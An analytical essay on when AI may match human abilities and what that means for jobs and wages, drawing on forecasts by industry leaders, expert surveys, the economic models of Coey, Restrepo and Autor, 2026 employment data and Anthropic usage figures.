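Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, his forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. He said some of his engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote, and he thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He accepted that AI can't speed up every part of its development,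 because making chips and training models take time.

Amodei gave a separate, later timeline for jobs. He stood by his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He said some jobs would remain even if AI were better at everything after two years, because employers take time to replace people and labour markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved to factories and later to offices. He worries that AI will improve too quickly for labour markets to adapt.

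Hassabis expected a slower course. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and he also spoke of five to ten years. He expected slower progress in the natural sciences than in programming and mathematics, because a chemist may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction was right. He thought that forming a new hypothesis is much harder than settling an existing one, and that AI may lack "one or two missing ingredients" for it. Amodei said their forecasts differed because they disagreed about how fast AI will take over the work of improving itself.

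Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many of the field's leaders, shortened his forecast in 2026. A year earlier he had given a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026) quotes his November 2026 prediction that by 2030 AI would be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that Patel thought AI could match the best AI researchers in a couple of years and possibly in months.

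Patel changed his mind in large part because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics, but his own earlier experience is a reason to be cautious about reading too much into that progress. In 2023 he asked Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson replied that it would be another benchmark like the others. AI won gold in 2025, and Patel conceded in *Grant Sanderson* (2026) that Sanderson had been right. Solving famous open problems is much more impressive than solving olympiad questions, but a computer can check the solutions to both.

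Mathematicians' forecasts can also become outdated quickly. In March 2026 Patel published an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, with a chapter titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer" (Patel, in *Terence Tao*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November fits this view, but the answer to the invariant subspace problem two weeks later fits it badly, because it seems to have needed very little human input.

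### The case for decades

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower progress, told Patel in April 2025 that AI was about thirty years from doing everything people can do remotely. Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed with him, expected it about five years sooner. Erdil argued that AI was good at things people find hard, such as mathematics, and bad at things they find easy, such as acting sensibly for long periods, using common sense and handling physical objects. Evolution may have needed a very long time to produce those abilities, so they may be much harder to reproduce than skills people learned recently.

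AI has since become much better at long tasks, at least in software, and Erdil now expects full automation sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, he put his median date at 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029. His expected wait had fallen from thirty years to fourteen in nineteen months. Erdil is one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines, yet his median is now well within the thirty years that Suleyman asked Harris to think about.

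The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan defended this view in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). He allowed that a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself, could make their framework wrong, but argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different, with people using AI to do far more than they can now.

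In June 2026, Hinton explained why his forecast about radiologists had failed, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). When AI makes it cheaper to read scans, hospitals order more of them. Hinton had also based his picture of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a post only interpreting images.

Amodei and Narayanan therefore agree that jobs will change later than AI's capabilities. They disagree about whether the delay will last a few years or a few decades, and the answer may depend on competition. If a cautious accountancy firm keeps its staff while a new firm does the same work with AI at a tenth of the price, the cautious firm may lose its clients before it decides whether to adopt AI. Suleyman told Mogilko that everyone would have a team of AI agents, which would make companies easy to start and cause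 "unbelievable amounts of competition". Competition will speed up adoption less in hospitals and courts, where the law limits who may offer the service.

### What the surveys found

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined answers give each outcome a 50% chance.

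| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 (2,778 researchers) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The answers about tasks and the answers about occupations are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, says the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the questions and definitions may explain part of it. One guess is that "task" makes people think of something well defined, while "accountant" also makes them think of the job's less predictable problems, such as a missing invoice. The earlier date, for tasks, gets far more publicity. AI Impacts' *How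 should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions, which is fairer than quoting either alone.

In 2016 the researchers put the date for every task at 2061, so eight years of progress brought it forward by nineteen years. The latest survey may still be too cautious. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts published the results more than 18 months after collecting them. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these conferences.

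A newer survey uses a more demanding definition. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals at nine-tenths or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median answers:

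| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Expected year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI succeeds at 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |

The experts' 50% date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. If an expert gives that an 80% chance, their overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance given arrival reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% point at 2050 and their 75% point at 2065, so their overall 50% date is around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

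The answer can change by decades depending on how AGI is defined. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. In the same poll, 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must expect that breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened. The poll is small, and its definition of AGI is much less demanding than one that requires outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every office job.

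None of these questions covers when firms will use AI in place of people, and forecasts on that subject predict much less change. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted in 2025 that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders were predicting overall unemployment of 10% to 20%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In another survey, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's effect on the economy by 2030. Respondents expected moderate progress in AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, according to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* Even if AI progressed rapidly, only industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. But the fastest scenarios included a fall in the share of people working or looking for work,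 according to Chivers's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026).

### How have earlier forecasts done?

Forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
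|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
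| Large effects on national income and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI's progress than most. The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar reward. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved 28 years before that date. According to Wladawsky-Berger, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given only a 20% chance that AI would substantially help with a very hard mathematical problem by 2030.

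The forecast errors were much smaller for measures closer to ordinary work. The FrontierMath score was nearly three times the forecast, the share of tasks done with AI's help was about 1.4 times the forecast, and the forecast of no large effect on jobs was right. So the underestimates of benchmark scores are weak evidence that adoption will also be faster than expected. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania also separates AI's abilities from its economic effects. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Still, firms can't adopt an ability before it exists, so adoption can start earlier if abilities arrive years early.

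AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a very different impression. By August 2026 this anonymous website had settled five of the twelve predictions it tracks, and only the olympiad gold had come true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by the end of 2025, be smarter than any human by then, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site chooses the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, whereas Todd mostly scored people who had given careful numbers. Amodei, who made the code prediction, says it came true inside Anthropic, but Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) still counts it as clearly wrong. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders say will happen in six months happens in six to eighteen months.

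Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has one of the longest records of forecasting human-level AI. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would need and how fast companies were acquiring that computation, which gave a date in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved the date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her 2020 assumptions held up but that the original date was about twenty years too late. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, she said she expected that in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer.

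Her short-term forecasts had the same trouble at first. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model reached about 12 hours in February, and she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she now expected more than 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, much closer to her first forecast than to her second. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison isn't exact.

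Forecasters who keep moving their dates earlier have probably been leaving something out. Anyone who expects next year's forecast to be earlier should move this year's forecast now. This is a good reason to distrust late dates for AI capability, though Cotra's second guess suggests that forecasters can overcorrect.

### Does the date matter?

If AI will eventually work without people, the date matters because it determines how much people can do beforehand. Suleyman told Harris that five, ten or fifteen years made no difference. He has a point, because the outcome would be the same in 2030 or 2060, and people often treat uncertainty about the date as a reason not to think about it.

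Suppose a working life lasts 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every stage. Then 2.5% retire each year. The table shows how much of the change retirement could absorb, and how the change would affect an American who finishes high school in 2026 and wants to be a radiologist. That takes about 13 years of college, medical school and hospital training.

| AI can do the whole job in | Today's workers retired by then | The future radiologist |
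|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2031) | 12.5% | Has finished one year of medical school |
| 15 years (2041) | 37.5% | Has been qualified for two years |
| 30 years (2056) | 75% | Has been qualified for 17 years and is about 48 |

With thirty years' notice, employers could cut an occupation by three-quarters without dismissing anyone, simply by not replacing people who retire, although this would close the occupation to young people. With five years' notice, they could cut only an eighth of the jobs that way. For the student, training pays for itself many times over if AI takes thirty years to become able to do the work. If it takes five, the student will have spent years and a great deal of money preparing for work that AI can do.

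Governments need longer still. In 1983 the United States Congress raised the age for a full public pension from 65 to 67, but phased the change in so slowly that it finishes in 2027, 44 years later. Replacing the system's funding would be a bigger change than that. The money comes largely from a tax on wages, so if AI took over much of the paid work, politicians would have to agree on a new source. They can act faster in a crisis, but people close to retirement would then have no time to make other plans.

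Some of the people building AI would like more time, which makes sense only if the date matters. At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than he predicted might be good for society, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's dates to his own: "I wish we had five to 10 years". Suleyman's proposals for containment include controlling the supply of advanced chips to buy time, though he warns against relying too much on delay.

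Suleyman has also given advice that depends on how soon automation comes. When Mogilko asked him whether she should save for college for her children, aged five and four, he said "Yeah, probably not", then added that it was really hard to judge. The children will reach college age around 2038 and 2039, just before Erdil's median date for full automation. If Erdil is right, the savings might do little for their careers. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, the children could have a decade or more of work in which a degree still helps. Parents can spend unneeded savings on something else, but they can't make up for years of not saving once the children turn 18.

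## Would people still be needed if AI could do every task?

A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. People might likewise still have work even if AI were better at every task. They could earn money by doing the tasks that hold up the rest of the work, or by doing tasks that would keep AI from more valuable work. How much they would earn is a separate question.

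### The slowest step

Coey (2026) divides work into A, the tasks that AI can do, and B, the bottleneck tasks that it can't. Output is the smaller of the two:

Y = min(A, B)

A software company that can write ten features a week, but can work out what customers want from only two of them, will ship two useful features a week. Coey's B includes everything that keeps a firm focused on what the market rewards, such as the taste to know what to make and the credibility to get colleagues to agree. Coey notes that people already call products with a lot of A and very little B "slop".

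Suppose the company has five programmers and five people who deal with customers, and each feature takes an hour of each kind of work. They finish five features an hour, and if everyone earns the same, an hour's pay is worth half a feature. Then AI makes programming almost free.

- **If the programmers can learn to deal with customers,** ten people do B, output doubles, and an hour's pay can rise to the value of a whole feature.
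- **If they can't,** output stays at five. The five people who do B can claim nearly all of its value, and the programmers can earn no more than the AI costs.

Pay for B doubles either way, because B is now the only scarce input to a feature. This assumes that customers will buy everything the company makes at the old price. If they won't, some of the gain goes to them.

Anthropic's staff seem to be at this stage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Human attention had become the bottleneck, and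 hiring managers cared more about judgement and less about technical expertise.

The employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, which is what Coey would expect. If someone spends half their time programming and half in meetings, halving the meetings raises their output by a third, since an hour's work now takes 45 minutes. Once AI makes the programming instant, halving the meetings doubles their output. So the faster AI does one task, the more a firm gains from automating part of the other. Coey expects firms to automate the bottlenecks one by one until the "centaur age" ends. The people who did the last of the unautomated work would then lose the scarcity that had raised their pay, and they too could earn no more than the AI costs.

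### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even an AI that could do every task couldn't do them all at once. Suppose an hour of computing costs $10, and an AI can use it to draft 100 contracts or give 20 lessons. In an hour, a person can draft one contract or give one lesson.

| | Contracts per hour | Lessons per hour | Contracts given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

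Suppose an AI teaches 20 times as fast as a person. If the person teaches for an hour, the AI saves three minutes, enough to draft five more contracts. If the person drafts a contract instead, the AI saves only 36 seconds. So the two produce the most when the person teaches, even though the AI teaches faster. Economists call this comparative advantage, and David Ricardo used it two centuries ago to explain why a country gains from trade even if its partner makes everything more efficiently.

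But the AI can provide a lesson for 50 cents, so a customer who thinks the two lessons are equally good won't pay the person more than that. The person would earn only 10 cents an hour drafting contracts. By this argument, the person would still have work, but it might not pay enough to live on.

The limit on the teacher's pay depends on the price of computing. If companies could earn $1,000 an hour by using computing to design drugs, computing would cost $1,000 an hour, an AI lesson would cost $50, and the teacher could charge up to $50 too. If AI gets cheaper, the limit falls, so anyone relying on comparative advantage for a good income needs computing to stay expensive.

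### An economy that can grow without people

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, has worked out where these two arguments lead in the long run. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with some finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing without limit.

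Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its price. Likely examples are producing food and energy and advancing science. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and customer support, can stay the same size while everything else grows. He concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and that some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

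Comparative advantage doesn't reserve bottleneck work for people, because the AI economy keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Suppose lessons are a bottleneck and only people teach. The number of teachers then limits the number of lessons, while AI drafts ever more contracts. Each extra contract becomes worth less relative to an extra lesson, until an hour of computing earns more from teaching than from drafting contracts. AI then starts teaching too, and the cost of its lessons sets the price of all lessons, including those taught by people.

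In a competitive market this gives two results:

- A person's wage = the price of a unit of computation × the computation AI needs to do the most demanding work that person can do. For the teacher, that is $10 × 1/20 of an hour, or 50 cents.
- Labour's share of income is at most H / (Q + H), where H is the computation needed to reproduce everyone's work and Q is the computation available. As Q grows, the share falls towards zero.

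Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computers at about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have 80,000 to eight million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every nine months, as sales of AI chips have been doing, it would match the brains' capacity in 12 to 17 years, and labour's share of income could then be no more than half. This could happen sooner, because AI may need much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

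Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo raises that only as an "intriguing possibility". Even if this happened, people would keep such work only as long as they were paid less than the computation to replace them would cost.

Wages could change in different ways before AI can do every task. If computation is scarce, Restrepo expects AI to take over gradually and wages to change smoothly. If computation is plentiful and AI is limited by its abilities, people with a skill AI lacks can earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI learns the last thing only they could do. In that case, someone doing B in Coey's company would see their pay rise and then collapse.

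### Could wages still rise?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group end up earning more than they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and produce as much as before. If the economy is efficient and they don't do this, they must already be earning at least as much as they would there.

That can be consistent with a teacher earning 50 cents an hour, because what the pay is worth depends on prices. Before AI, an hour of the teacher's work produced one lesson or one contract. Now an hour's pay buys one lesson or five contracts. If AI can make everything else the teacher needs as cheaply, 50 cents may buy a lot.

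The teacher also needs somewhere to live, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the AI economy competes with the zone for something scarce, such as land. He replies that AI will help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that combined income from wages and land would still rise. That rise would help a teacher who owns a house much more than one who rents.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers will benefit. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could therefore end up better off than before computers but worse off than they are now. Past automation has lowered wages when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that firms would keep paying workers the full value of what they add if AI's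 owners gained overwhelming political power.

Their other main objection is that growth in computation is slowing. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance for the price fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, and they argue that algorithms will eventually reach limits too. People might then remain cheaper than AI for a long time at tasks AI can technically do. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16% and the average person 62%, as a task that consumes enormous computation for little gain. By November 2026, however, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The objection about chips still stands, but slower growth would only delay Restrepo's outcome unless growth stopped altogether.

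### Autor's case for spreading expertise

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, rejects the idea that AI and people are in a race. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he quotes Suleyman's question in *The Coming Wave* about how people will compete with such a general technology. He says such views are "likely wrong" because they treat innovation as only automation. He writes that airplanes don't compete with their passengers, who couldn't fly without them.

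Autor argues that expertise pays well when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the controllers earned a median of $132,250 and the guards $33,380, because most controllers could do the guards' job but most guards could not do the controllers'. Computers made information easy to get, which raised the value of doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use it to make decisions. They also took over much of the routine office work done by people without degrees. Autor thinks AI could do the reverse by guiding more workers through decisions that only professionals make now.

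His model for this is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, with a median salary of $125,900. Technology helped, but the profession existed only because nurses and doctors had set up training, created a certificate and won changes in the law despite opposition from the doctors' main lobby.

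Autor also cites experiments in which AI helped the weakest workers most. In one study, the least effective writers using ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer without it. In another, new customer service agents using AI took three months to reach a level that had previously taken ten. These results show augmentation, but Autor gives no comparison with AI working alone.

If AI lets a beginner write as well as an average professional, writing well is no longer scarce and should pay less. This is a difficulty for Autor, who recognises it and says the real risk to workers is "the devaluation of expertise", not a shortage of jobs. He expects ageing countries to run out of workers before they run out of work, which is reasonable unless AI does enough of the work to fill the gap.

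Autor's argument therefore depends on whether AI remains a tool that needs a skilled user. He compares AI to a YouTube video on replacing a fuse box, which helps an electrician but endangers an amateur whose fuse box looks different from the one in the video. The comparison works as long as AI can't handle the unfamiliar fuse box itself. He calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", and it is persuasive as such a claim. But it doesn't show what a nurse practitioner would add to an AI that diagnoses better than she does, even in unusual cases.

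### Reasons that don't depend on ability

Some reasons for involving people would remain even if AI were better at everything. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) expect the advantage of combining different abilities to fade as AI improves, but argue that people will still take part because they are responsible for the result, value the activity, or discover what they want only by taking part. Other people may also prefer a human provider. Fourati and colleagues explain why people would participate, but not why anyone would pay them.

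People may still be needed to take responsibility for AI's decisions. For example, a doctor may have to approve a treatment that an AI chose. This would be paid work, but there may not be much of it. If a consultation takes a doctor 20 minutes today and approving the AI's decision takes one minute, a hospital would need one doctor for every 20 it has now, unless it treated many more patients. Requiring doctors to check more carefully would preserve more jobs but cost patients or taxpayers more.

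People do some activities for what they get from doing them. A student works through a proof to learn from it, though a computer could print the answer, and people garden, cook and play chess for pleasure. These activities can fill a life without providing an income, and students usually pay to study.

**Goals that form along the way.** Fourati and colleagues think the strongest reason people would still be needed is that they form some of their goals only as the work proceeds. A couple planning a kitchen might believe they care equally about quality and cost, then see from the drafts that cost hardly varies and decide to put quality first. An AI couldn't have looked up this preference beforehand, because the couple hadn't formed it. But as the customers, they will take part without pay, and if the AI draws the plans, they don't need a designer. The need for people to form goals therefore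 creates paid work mainly for those who decide on behalf of others, such as managers and judges.

People might still be needed where customers value having a human provide the service. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle is much of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends far. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best therapists, knew its patient perfectly and was available at any hour. In his model, enough computation can make up for any lack of a human touch.

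This disagreement matters a great deal for labour's share of income. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services they would accept only from other people, up to a fifth of all income would go to those providers, however large the AI economy became. Labour's share would never approach zero. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on services such as healthcare, education and entertainment, so a fifth is not an absurd figure.

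Such spending might still support few jobs if it goes to people like tennis champions, whom millions can watch at once, rather than to waiters or carers, who can look after only a few people at a time. The preference for human workers can also weaken when they cost more than AI. Many parents might choose a human teacher at the same price, but fewer would pay $20 for a lesson when an AI lesson costs 50 cents, especially if their own wages had fallen. Nobody knows how strong these preferences will be, because people have rarely had to choose between a human professional and an AI that was clearly better.

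### What has happened to jobs

Employment figures from 2026 show an economy still far from the one Restrepo imagines. McCrory (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, says in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that there is no job in which AI systematically does all the tasks.

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms and sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of their work AI could affect.

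| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |

There is no sign of mass unemployment here, but employment among young people in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by 11%, while that of their peers has grown by 10%. It is now 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

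Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found few layoffs but less hiring. At Anthropic itself, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today. Base pay has hardly changed so far.

The pattern fits Coey's model fairly well. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do the task for them, and in jobs that depend on knowledge that someone can write down. Where people use AI to help them do the work themselves, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. The pattern fits Autor's hopes less well. He may be right that AI helps beginners most, but employers don't have to hire more beginners if beginners learn faster, and may give their work to AI.

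Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP figures than in national surveys. Other evidence supports the AI explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but nobody can yet say how much.

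European evidence is thinner. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, finds an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, but concludes that economists can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. It also warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Firms' own expectations are mixed. In the euro area, manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster growth in employment, according to Banque de France (2026). But Genre and Parpais report that, in a survey of about 7,000 French firms early in 2026, firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Both expectations could be right if the firms that use AI most are growing and taking business from others.

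### How often people hand the whole task over

Anthropic publishes figures on whether people use Claude to augment or automate their work. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, improves a draft with Claude over several rounds or asks Claude to check their work, and as automation if Claude does the task with little input from the user. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares for Anthropic's chat service up to November 2025, and PPC Land reports a later share.

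| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Not reported |

There is little sign in these shares that augmentation is ending. Automation briefly overtook augmentation in the summer of 2025 and then fell back. Appel and colleagues think new features may have encouraged people to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over to it, though they still see a longer-term trend towards automation.

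Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software use it differently from people in the chat service. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of the businesses' use as automation. That share fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic's system classifies the work. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that programming tasks were moving from the chat service into these more automated channels. Augmentation's share of chat use can therefore hold steady because the tasks people most readily automate are leaving chat.

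In figures that Anthropic (2026) published in June, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, took a single human instruction.

Anthropic's categories describe how people work with Claude but don't measure whether people improve the result. In the June survey of about 9,700 regular users, those who handed over the most work were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. That fits the first stage of Coey's model, in which people who use AI to produce large amounts of A do well, although AI enthusiasts may just be more willing to delegate. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

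## Does powerful AI become cheap and available to everyone?

If people can earn no more than it would cost to replace them with AI, the price of AI matters to them as much as its ability. Suleyman expects that price to keep falling and AI to spread, as he thinks every useful general-purpose technology has, from fire to electricity. One example he gave Harris is light. The work that bought 50 minutes of it in the eighteenth century now buys 50 years, about half a million times as much. He thinks that in 10 or 15 years billions of people will have the best doctor, teacher and personal assistant in the world, and that the rich will be ahead only for a time. In November 2025 he told Mogilko that medical "superintelligence" would cost $20 a month, according to The Singju Post.

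His rule is partly true by definition, because a technology that stays expensive never becomes general-purpose and so never gets listed beside fire and electricity. Supersonic passenger flight was useful to the few who could afford it, but it never became cheap, and airlines gave it up in 2003. AI's record since Suleyman spoke is better evidence.

### A forecast that came true early

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In August 2023, Suleyman told Harris that models with 2 billion parameters had broadly the same abilities and were extremely cheap to run. He expected the best models of 2023, including GPT-4 and Inflection's own, to be open source in two to three years, that is, between August 2025 and August 2026.

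Suleyman's prediction came true in less than a year, at least a year sooner than he expected. Meta released the weights (the trained parameters) of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, had first reached the same score 71 days earlier, more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that the lead of closed models shrank from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to half a point that August.

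These models are not strictly open source, because their developers publish the weights but not full details of how they assembled the training data. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, and none met the training-data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

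Suleyman welcomed open models like those of 2023. He worried about models a hundred to ten thousand times larger, which he thought could give individuals the power of organisations or even states. He expected developers to be training models a thousand times larger by 2026. He conceded in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* that stopping their spread might be like trying to catch rain in your hands.

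### How fast the price falls

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Their research group, Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score over three years on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. If the trend holds, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. But the rate depends on the kind of task and how long AI has been able to do it.

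| | Fall in price per year | $1 task after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 13-fold | 8 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Games | 7- to 10-fold | 10–14 cents | 1–2 cents |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 5–6 cents | 0.3–0.4 cents |
| Abilities AI has had for two years | 4.7-fold | 21 cents | 4.5 cents |

The price of achieving a given score with AI falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, at a rate equal to 75-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors offer it too.

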